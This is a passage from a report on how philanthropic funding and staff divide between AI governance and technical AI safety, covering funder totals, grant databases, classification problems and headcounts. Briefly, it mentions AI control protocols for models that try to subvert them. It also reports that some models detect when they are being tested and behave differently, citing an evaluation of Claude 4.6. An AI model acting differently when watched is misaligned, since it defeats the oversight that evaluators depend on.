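# Available evidence for comparing returns to AI governance and technical AI safety funding

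## What is being compared and what a fair comparison would need

Philanthropists who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pay mostly for two kinds of work. *Technical safety work* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they don't. *Governance work* is research, advice and advocacy meant to change the laws, institutions, standards and company policies under which people build and use AI. The two compete for the same money, and funders rarely explain how they weigh one against the other.

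The question is more pressing in 2026 because funding is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is planning for a wave of new philanthropic funding, though it does not know how much will come or when. Nearly every funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the charitable grants platform Manifund, expects to give more in 2026 than in 2025.

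### Two kinds of work, and the cases in between

Redwood Research, a laboratory, works on "AI control", which means protocols for running an AI model safely even if the model actively tries to subvert them. Theorem, a startup that began as a research nonprofit, builds tools to verify mathematically that AI-written software is correct. Both are clearly technical, and Coefficient Giving described its support for them in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

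On the governance side, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Work on bills is also clearly governance work. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's account of Coefficient Giving's strategy, gives the example of California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices.

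Luke Muehlhauser, who has long run the same funder's AI governance programme, defined AI governance in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society, explicitly including institutions outside the state. So a company's promise to add safeguards once its models reach a dangerous level of capability counts as governance, even though the safeguards themselves are engineering.

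Much work falls between AI governance and technical AI safety, and experts classify it differently. One example is dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes evaluations in a research agenda limited to technical AI safety, with policy research out of scope. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) puts reliable evaluations under governance because they help policymakers see where to intervene. Stephen Casper worked on both documents, so the difference is not a split between rival camps. Berger and Oehlsen avoid the choice by sorting grants into visibility, safeguards and capacity, with evaluations under visibility alongside journalism.

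Technical governance is also hard to classify. Suppose several governments agreed to forbid very large training runs. Inspectors would need a way to check that the computing hardware they knew about was not running one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this problem at length. Solving it takes hardware engineers and cryptographers, but the purpose is to make a treaty enforceable. Reuel and colleagues classify such work as governance, whatever skills it takes, because it supports governance and does not directly make AI systems safer. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance likewise lists it alongside policy, law and international coordination. Casper and colleagues, though, include hardware that lets companies or states prove they are honouring commitments in an agenda that contains no policy research.

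Sorting by purpose seems the better rule for a funder. A verification chip doesn't reduce risk until there is an agreement for it to verify, so its return depends on politics much more directly than the return on Redwood's protocols does.

The rule does not settle some cases, such as information security, which here mostly means stopping thieves from copying a trained model. Berger and Oehlsen list it among technical safety methods, while Reuel and colleagues place it under governance. Coefficient Giving classified its grants to two think tanks for model security work as "policy research".

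Field-building (training, fellowships, events and infrastructure that bring people into either kind of work) is hard to classify because nobody knows at the time what the trainees will end up doing. The fellowship programme MATS, for example, offers mentors in both technical safety and governance. Other grants are hard to classify because they fund both kinds of work. When Muehlhauser listed Open Philanthropy's governance spending, he marked whether more than 90%, 35–90% or less than 35% of each grant supported governance, and said these were "just guesses". Any total for either field depends partly on similar guesses.

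### Average and marginal return

*Average return* is the total benefit of a body of work divided by its total cost, and *marginal return* is the benefit of the next dollar. If B(C) is the benefit a field has produced from spending C, the average return is B(C)/C and the marginal return is the slope of B at C. *EA Concept: Thinking at the Margin* illustrates the difference with the usual example of water and diamonds. Water keeps people alive, so its average value is enormous, but someone with a working tap would pay almost nothing for another gallon.

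A funder deciding where to send money needs the marginal figure, and it can point the opposite way from the average. Here are two invented fields:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $100 million | $10 million |
| Benefit so far | 1,000 units | 50 units |
| Average return | 10 units per $1 million | 5 units per $1 million |
| Benefit of the next $10 million | 20 units | 40 units |
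| Marginal return | 2 units per $1 million | 4 units per $1 million |

Suppose field A has done twice as much good per dollar as field B, but the next $10 million would do twice as much good in B. This could happen if A's funders have already paid for its best projects, while B has capable people waiting for money. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* makes the general point that the area which deserves the most resources overall may not be the best place for additional ones.

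The smaller field does not always come out ahead. If B's 40 units were 10, A would lead on both measures, with the same history of spending and benefit. If returns diminish steadily, a field's average return sets an upper limit on its marginal return, but no lower limit. In a young field, where one good institution can make the next grant more useful, returns may rise for a while, and then the average is not an upper limit either.

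### Counterfactuals and theories of change

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to lower risk. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funded work. Muehlhauser opened his account of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking with a nuclear policy case that illustrates both.

Sometimes each step from a foundation's funding to a policy's results can be traced. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal and presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill to help former Soviet states decommission their weapons, Congress passed it, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads.

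It is less clear what would have happened without the grants. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. But Carter and William Perry wrote in a book, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The foundations' funding may therefore have led to the whole programme, started it a few weeks earlier, or had an effect somewhere in between. Muehlhauser offered the case as an example of how large the effects of governance can be, and it does illustrate that. But it is a famous case picked because it succeeded, so it gives no idea of how often such grants achieve nothing.

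The chains for AI are longer and mostly unfinished. In technical work, researchers must find a method, show that it works on the strongest models, and get developers to use it. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that developers often fail to adopt methods that work. This may not hold for the catastrophes funders have in mind, which are far larger than those incidents. A governance proposal has to become law or company policy, regulators or staff have to enforce it, and following it has to lower the risk.

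### Four requirements

A fair comparison of the two fields needs a common outcome measure, the costs in each field, an estimate of what would have happened without the funding, and the marginal return at current spending.

The outcome measure is the hardest of these to supply, because papers and statutes have no common unit. Writing in 2020 for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe described research as a way of building assets that help people make later decisions well, including expertise, credibility and connections as well as written answers. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside the research product. For safety research, he thought the product mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value. If he is roughly right, counting publications understates the value of both fields, and understates it more for governance.

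A few people use a single unit. In *Stop asking how good is this to decide between donation*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, gave his team's current thresholds of roughly $700 million per "1% future-improvement" for direct US political donations and $3 billion for opportunities at charities. A shared unit is the right form for a comparison, but these numbers are judgements, and they compare political with charitable giving. Charities do both technical and governance work, so the thresholds don't separate the two.

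Any unit of comparison has to allow for harm. Muehlhauser worked through an example for Open Philanthropy. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, so it costs $25,000 per expected unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. He had encountered uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm more often in governance than in technical work, though it occurs in both. For instance, tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to states with lower safety standards.

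A grant's cost to the donor can differ from its face value. US donors can deduct gifts to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but the law limits how much those charities may lobby. Donors can't deduct gifts to groups under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. After federal tax, the gift costs the donor $658,750, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $1 million. Grants also take staff time, which Coefficient Giving named as the main thing that keeps it from scaling its impact, so a grant that takes months to arrange uses more of a grantmaker's resources than its face value shows.

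*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a 2026 forum post, gives reasons to think that funding in both fields may have less counterfactual impact than it appears to, because companies can change their own spending in response. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, and in a simple model they spend on safety until another dollar there earns them no more than a dollar spent on making models more capable. A philanthropist who pays for safety work that companies would find useful may therefore only save them money they would have spent anyway. This is less of a problem for work that guards against catastrophe without helping the business. Companies can also offset advocacy by lobbying more. The post doesn't estimate the size of either effect, which a funder would need to know.

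The slope is not a fixed property of a field. It depends partly on who is giving. Coefficient Giving has pointed out that policy groups benefit from funders who fit their political setting, so a conservative group gains more from an identifiably conservative donor. Some of its grantees also want less than half of their money from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can make room for another from an existing one. The slope in one field also depends on progress in the other. Dafoe observed that governance and technical safety are sometimes substitutes, since less competition between developers eases the burden on safety research, and sometimes complements, as when a technical means of verification makes an international agreement possible. A small donor needs to know only the current slope, but a funder large enough to change a field's total budget also needs to know how fast the slope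 flattens.

### Why nobody can observe the outcome directly

These funders want to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Nobody can observe that probability directly, and there are no past cases to count.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs does not help much either. Suppose that successful work would halve the annual chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one would be about 90% if the work succeeded and about 82% if it had no effect. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the work succeeded, and it would not show which field deserved the credit. Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without the grants.

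Funders therefore fall back on what they can observe. For technical work this is often test results, but Casper and colleagues report persistent difficulty in using current tests to predict a system's worst-case risks. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Governance results, such as laws passed or warheads dismantled, are easier to count, but nobody observes whether a law lowers risk.

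Even a fall in the number of AI accidents would be ambiguous. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argues that visible failures alarm companies and governments, and that this alarm leads to more effort on safety. Work that makes failures rarer also reduces the alarm, so the effort may fall too.

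## Grant records and budgets: how much is spent on each side

Grant records show that philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown very fast, but they show much less clearly how the money divides between technical safety and governance. The largest funders don't publish that split, so the people who compile databases have to work it out themselves. Governance's share for 2023 can range from 11% to 85%, depending on how they classify a single British government programme.

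### The main funders

Coefficient Giving mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit with interests in AI, animal welfare and democracy. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish arms, pools money from more than a dozen donors, mostly for work in Asia and Europe.

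The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders advise a few donors, mainly the investor Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, uses a similar process. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes quick grants to fill time-sensitive gaps, and Schmidt Sciences supports academic research.

Manifund collects these funders' totals in its bulletin, most recently on 1 November 2026. The totals cover AI safety in the broad sense, so they include governance grants.

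| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
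| AISTOF | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

On these numbers, spending more than triples in a year, and Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. These percentages are rough because the 2026 column combines money already granted with targets and guesses.

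Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit across all its causes.

Some dollars also appear in the table twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The table also has fewer independent donors than rows. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons.

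For a few funders, it is fairly clear which side the money goes to. AI governance is Macroscopic's only named AI programme. Astralis supports groups such as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Schmidt Sciences pays for technical research at universities. Together they account for $220 million, or 12%, of the 2026 sum. The bulletin gives no split for the organisations that provide the other 88%, so the ratio for philanthropy as a whole depends on how those funders, above all Coefficient Giving, divide their money.

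### Does Coefficient Giving's total include governance?

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It described these totals as covering its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", which, read literally, excludes governance.

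Other evidence suggests that the September figure does include governance. The same announcement gives as an example a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient's AI teams to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money in 2026. His figure should include governance, since his own team is one of them. If the September figure excluded governance, it should be noticeably lower than his, but it isn't. This comparison is weak evidence because both numbers are round, they are four months apart, and plans were growing in the meantime.

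A reorganisation makes the 2026 figure even harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says US AI policy grants are moving from Muehlhauser's team to a new public policy team, which also oversees a fund for economic growth. Muehlhauser's team keeps international policy and may still make some US grants for a while. So even if the 2025 total included US policy work, the 2026 total might not, and calculating growth from them would then compare different sets of grants.

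A tighter figure exists for technical work. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), giving by its technical AI safety team rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting that from the broader totals gives a rough picture of the rest:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad total | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
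| Remainder | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |

The remainder includes security, field-building and possibly governance. If the total includes governance, Coefficient Giving spent at most $194 million on it in 2025, and probably much less, since the remainder also covers field-building. If the total excludes governance, these figures put no limit on governance spending. Either way, technical grants rose from 27% of the broad total to 45%, which is the clearest public sign of how the largest funder's spending shifted in 2025. However, the subtraction assumes that two documents written six months apart count grants in the same way.

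Projecting the trend forward would be unwise. In the March 2026 letter, the organisation warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but six months later it expected the total to nearly triple.

### What the grant databases contain

A researcher can also estimate the split from individual grants. For many years, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) filed governance and technical grants under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The heading covered both $240,597 for the Institute for Security and Technology to work on export controls for AI chips and $70,000 for Epoch to improve FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. Anyone counting governance grants in such a list has to classify each grant individually.

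The list is also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but Manifund found only 189 for that year in the public records of the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which covers the organisation's AI grants. The fund's public list for 2026 had 75 grants worth $240.6 million, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August alone. Manifund names three of the missing grants: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

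All three support technical work or recruit people into it, and adding them would double the fund's recorded total for the year. A ratio computed from the public list this autumn would therefore have greatly overstated governance funding relative to technical funding. Totals for past years also change. The 2025 total for a neighbouring Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

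The broadest public collection of grant records is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants, from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. By November, Trace had reached $3.5 billion and 4,900 grants. Automated programs gather most of the records from funders' websites, tax filings and older databases. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

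Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters its own estimate. For example, Trace credits AISTOF with $47 million over its lifetime, but only 9% of that is individual grants. The rest is lump sums with no recipient, so neither a person nor an AI can sort them into governance or technical work. Trace is useful for finding out who paid whom, but calculating a yearly ratio of governance to technical spending from it would require first checking a sample of the labels by hand, and then listing the unclassifiable money separately.

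Hand-sorting works well when the categories are very different. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned one or two causes to each of 89 organisations that SFF had recommended for funding, based on their websites. AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of the $34.2 million total. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure counts every organisation that might belong. The range is narrow because a website usually makes it obvious whether a group works on AI or on pandemics. The ​analysis does not split AI funding between governance and technical safety, which would be harder.

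A smaller dataset from 2026 does divide the money by research area. It lists 79 grants and programmes worth $763.6 million, each tied to a primary source. Governments account for about $339 million of this, or 44%, though some of those entries are announced budgets that may not have been spent. Coverage of philanthropy is incomplete. The itemised grants from Open Philanthropy add up to $177 million, while the dataset's own annual totals for that funder add up to roughly $305 million.

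The gaps are worst in particular areas, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The dataset contains only $1.04 million for interpretability, but Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for it in November 2023 alone. It is more likely that the compiler missed grants, or filed them under the recipient's general support, than that funders neglected one of the most popular areas of safety research.

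Older estimates of the whole field have the same weakness. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total AI safety spending at about $9 million for 2017. But in March of that year Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million for general support, and counts that include this grant put Open Philanthropy's spending alone at $43 million. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism community spent about $40 million on the field in 2019. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a range of $10–50 million for 2020. These figures show that the field was tiny by today's standards, but not whether governance or technical safety was growing faster.

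### One year, several ratios

In the 79-grant dataset, governance received $18.4 million in 2023 and technical safety received $24.6 million. Governance's share of the combined total was 43%.

Everything else includes a very large item. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, or about $125 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the UK AI Security Institute. The dataset files most of the institute's money under field-building. One could reasonably call it technical, because the institute tests models and funds alignment research. One could also call it governance, because it is part of a government and exists partly to inform policy. Here is what each choice does to the 2023 figures:

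| Treatment of the £100 million | Governance | Technical | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building, left out | $18.4 million | $24.6 million | 43% |
| All technical | $18.4 million | $149.6 million | 11% |
| Half to each | $80.9 million | $87.1 million | 48% |
| All governance | $143.4 million | $24.6 million | 85% |

The taskforce could not have spent the whole sum in 2023, but if only a fifth of it is counted in that year, governance's share still ranges from 27% to 64%.

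Even without the taskforce, the way grants are dated can change which side received more. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A database that dates grants by their award puts all of this in 2019. Spreading it evenly over the five years adds $11 million to governance in 2023 and raises that side to $29.4 million, ahead of technical work. Technical grants should be spread the same way. An $11 million, five-year grant to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2021 would add $2.2 million to the technical side, leaving governance with 52%. A full calculation would spread every multi-year grant, and it might reverse the order again.

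Whether evaluations count as governance or technical safety hardly affects the split for 2023, because nearly all of the $96.7 million that the dataset records for them dates from 2024 and 2025. It matters a great deal for all years combined. Of the $680 million that the compiler could assign to an area, $326.1 million went to field-building and $96.7 million to evaluations, which leaves about $257 million for all other areas. If field-building is excluded, moving evaluations from one side to the other changes governance's share by 27 percentage points (96.7 out of 353.9), however the $257 million divides. If field-building can also count toward either side, governance's share can vary by 62 points.

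Sorting by purpose, which seemed the best rule for a funder, narrows the band somewhat. About two thirds of the evaluation money belongs to government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. The EU's AI Office tests models to enforce the AI Act, so its $9.8 million counts as governance money under this rule. A grant to academics to find better ways to measure a model's abilities is harder to classify, because both developers and regulators will use the results. Field-building remains the larger problem, because its classification depends on the jobs trainees later take.

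### Money that grant databases miss

Grants are only part of the spending on either side. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, but they do not publish those teams' budgets. Multiplying each team's likely size by about twice the typical salary, to allow for overheads, gives an estimate. In around 2023, when Anthropic had 164 employees, this method gave $32 million a year (range $19–54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. The figure probably understated computing costs even then, and it is now far too old to use except as a sign that company spending was already comparable to philanthropic spending.

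Some company support is computing power rather than money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's funder table leaves out this commitment. At $50 million a year, it would rank above Lightcone Commons, but supplying its own product may cost NVIDIA less than that.

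Government programmes are easier to find but harder to add up. Besides the British institute, they include the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency (about $74 million), Canada's AI safety institute (C$50 million over five years) and Australia's (A$29.9 million over four years). Several funders may count the same money. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

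Almost all venture capital goes to the technical side, because investors can buy shares in a startup that sells security products but not in a think tank. Five safety and security startups (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Goodfire, Gray Swan and Lakera) have raised a total of about $268 million. Goodfire, which works on interpretability, raised $50 million in one round, nearly fifty times the total for interpretability grants in the 79-grant dataset. These investors expect a profit, so they would probably have invested much of this money without any philanthropic funding. It still matters to funders, because it may already pay for work that a grant would otherwise support.

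The distinction between grants and investments is becoming less clear. Coefficient Giving now invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that, according to the foundation, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A grant database could omit these investments or list them as donations to fight malaria.

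Political spending is the largest omission on the governance side. Much of it goes through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that such spending by AI safety donors grew before the midterm elections. Opponents of AI regulation had started with more money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC opposed to regulation that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. That sum is over five times the total for governance grants in the 79-grant dataset for 2023. By October 2026 the super PAC had reported a quarter with no new donations, while safety-aligned committees had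 become a major source of campaign money.

Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Lobbying groups under section 501(c)(4) publish their total spending in tax returns but generally don't have to name their donors. Industry lobbying on AI is hard to measure because companies that lobby the US federal government report their spending each quarter and list the issues they raised, but don't divide the money between issues. A technology company's total may therefore combine AI rules with tax, competition and immigration, and no public record separates them.

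It isn't obvious how to count money spent against regulation. It isn't part of the budget for governance work, but it can change what that budget achieves. If opponents are about to outspend a campaign, an extra dollar for the campaign might matter more than usual, or it might be wasted. Technical researchers rarely have opponents who pay to undo their results.

Including the omitted company research and venture capital would raise the technical share, while including the omitted election spending and 501(c)(4) groups would raise the governance share. Because there is no reliable total for company research or the 501(c)(4) groups, it is unclear which share would rise overall.

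### Spending as a measure of crowding

Funders care about these totals mostly because they indicate how crowded a field is. A common simplification is that each doubling of a field's spending adds the same benefit. The marginal return is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so if two fields are equally promising but one has half as much money as the other, the next dollar does twice as much good in the less-funded field.

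With the 2023 figures as recorded, this calculation makes the next governance dollar worth 1.3 technical dollars. Counting the British taskforce as technical raises that to about eight, while counting it as governance makes a technical dollar worth nearly six governance dollars. The calculation also assumes that the two fields are equally promising. Spending data can't test that assumption, and whether it holds is most of what a funder wants to know.

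Low spending can also make an area look neglected when the funder has set money aside but has too few grantmakers to give it away. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and writes that if the organisation hires one fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. He also explains that a group Coefficient Giving rates highly may still be short of funds because it wants other donors, is waiting in a queue, or has a next project that falls below the funder's standard. A new donor could do a lot of good if the group is waiting in the queue, but much less, at least by Coefficient Giving's standard, if its next project falls short.

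A dollar also doesn't buy the same amount of work in both fields. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to plan for larger computing budgets, so that they can do important technical research, and for higher salaries, so that they can compete for talent. Some of the growth in technical spending will therefore pay for computing and higher salaries, and the number of researchers may grow much more slowly than the budget.

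## Headcounts: how many people work on each side

Some funders prefer to count people, since spending more on computing doesn't add researchers. The usual unit is the *full-time equivalent* (FTE), meaning one person's full-time work. The main public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025.

### The 2025 count

McAleese used web searches and Google's AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, to find organisations, and also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of full-time-equivalent staff. He estimated that about 600 people work in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from 3 to about 1.2.

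"Non-technical" is broader than governance. It includes the European AI Office (50 FTEs) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), but also 20 forecasters at Epoch AI and 15 people at Open Philanthropy, which funds both sides. The organisations McAleese labels as advocacy have only 79 FTEs in total.

The numbers differ slightly between versions of the post and within the current one. Its text gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, but its table still lists 45 with 489. Readers had pointed out missing organisations, so he probably updated his spreadsheet but not the table. On the technical side, a commenter noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The table now lists it once, with 30, and the total fell from 645 to 629. Three groups that have since closed account for 25 of those FTEs, which leaves 604.

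Reclassifying evaluation work changes the totals far more than these corrections do. METR, Apollo Research and the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute, who all test models for dangerous behaviour, add up to 100 FTEs. McAleese counts them as technical. Counting them as governance instead gives 504 technical and 589 non-technical FTEs, making the non-technical group the larger one.

### Has governance grown faster?

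McAleese fitted curves to data from 2010 to 2025 and reported growth of 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical FTEs. The 30% figure cannot be a current rate, because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, which means adding the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth keeps falling.

Both curves also understate growth, because the model gives each organisation its present staff from the day it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear in 2010. The model's total for 2015 is about 50 people. A commenter objected that this was too high and that he would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed.

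His tables give founding dates, so a reader can use the 2025 lists to make a new estimate for 2022 and compare it with his original estimate.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, as estimated that year | 300 | 100 |
| 2022, from the 2025 tables | 386 | 294 |
| 2025, from the 2025 tables | 604 | 489 |
| Yearly growth from the first row | 26% | 70% |
| Yearly growth from the second row | 16% | 18% |

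The first method suggests that governance grew far faster than technical safety, and the second that the two grew at almost the same pace. The first exaggerates growth because McAleese's 2025 lists include more organisations, and he counted staff at some of them more generously. For example, he estimated about 4 FTEs in 2022 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. In 2025 he entered 25, and someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The second method understates growth because organisations that existed in 2022 have hired since.

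More than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now list "AI governance" as an interest, up from 45 in 2022, which also suggests growth. But researchers choose those labels themselves, and the term has become fashionable. Governance has clearly grown, but whether it has grown faster than technical safety is uncertain.

### Who is missing

Company staff are the most obvious omission. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) makes a rough estimate of the industry's safety staff. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI, and two or three are at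 xAI.

Replacing McAleese's 85 with 373 would raise the technical total to about 890. That is probably too high, because the 373 may include policy staff and content moderators, and the count is six months newer than his. His non-technical table is also incomplete, since it includes 10 policy staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft.

Academics are harder to count, since many spend only part of their time on safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing from his count. Conference papers suggest a much larger undercount. An AI classifier identified 999 safety papers among those accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a detectable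 link to a known safety organisation or funder. The classifier used a broad definition of safety and only the titles and abstracts, so many of the other papers' authors may not think of themselves as safety researchers.

On the governance side, the table's largest gap is probably people whose employers work on many subjects. It has no row for RAND or the Center for a New American Security, two American think tanks that publish on AI policy. It covers a few government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (25 non-technical FTEs besides its 50 technical ones), the European AI Office, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10). It leaves out Canada's AI safety institute, as well as the ministry officials and legislative aides who write AI rules, though a civil servant drafting such a rule may affect the outcome more than anyone in the table.

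80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. It describes the figure of 1,100 as a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. It does not divide its estimate between technical and governance work.

Training figures also suggest that McAleese's total is an undercount. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact courses now have full-time AI safety jobs, which would be almost the whole field by McAleese's count. More likely, the field is larger or BlueDot defines a safety job more broadly.

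The same guide cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows will train in 2026. If a typical fellowship lasts three months, the research fellows amount to 500 FTEs over the year. But "research" can include policy research, and "non-research" includes operations, so these numbers don't show the split between governance and technical safety either.

An older exercise shows how much the split depends on method. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the field from 300 people to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It combined three approaches:

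| Approach | Technical | Governance and strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in the AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 1.3 |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, adapted, with more academics | 580 | 100 | 5.8 |
| McAleese's 2022 count, re-sorted | 267 | 81 | 3.3 |

All three headcounts cover the same field in the same year. The geometric mean of their ratios is roughly three technical workers for each governance worker, but averaging does not resolve the disagreement about whom to include.

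### Spending per person

Dividing each side's funding by its headcount should show what it pays for a year of one person's work. The 79-grant dataset recorded $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023. Dividing these amounts by the 2025 headcounts of 600 and 500 gives about $41,000 per technical FTE and $37,000 per governance FTE.

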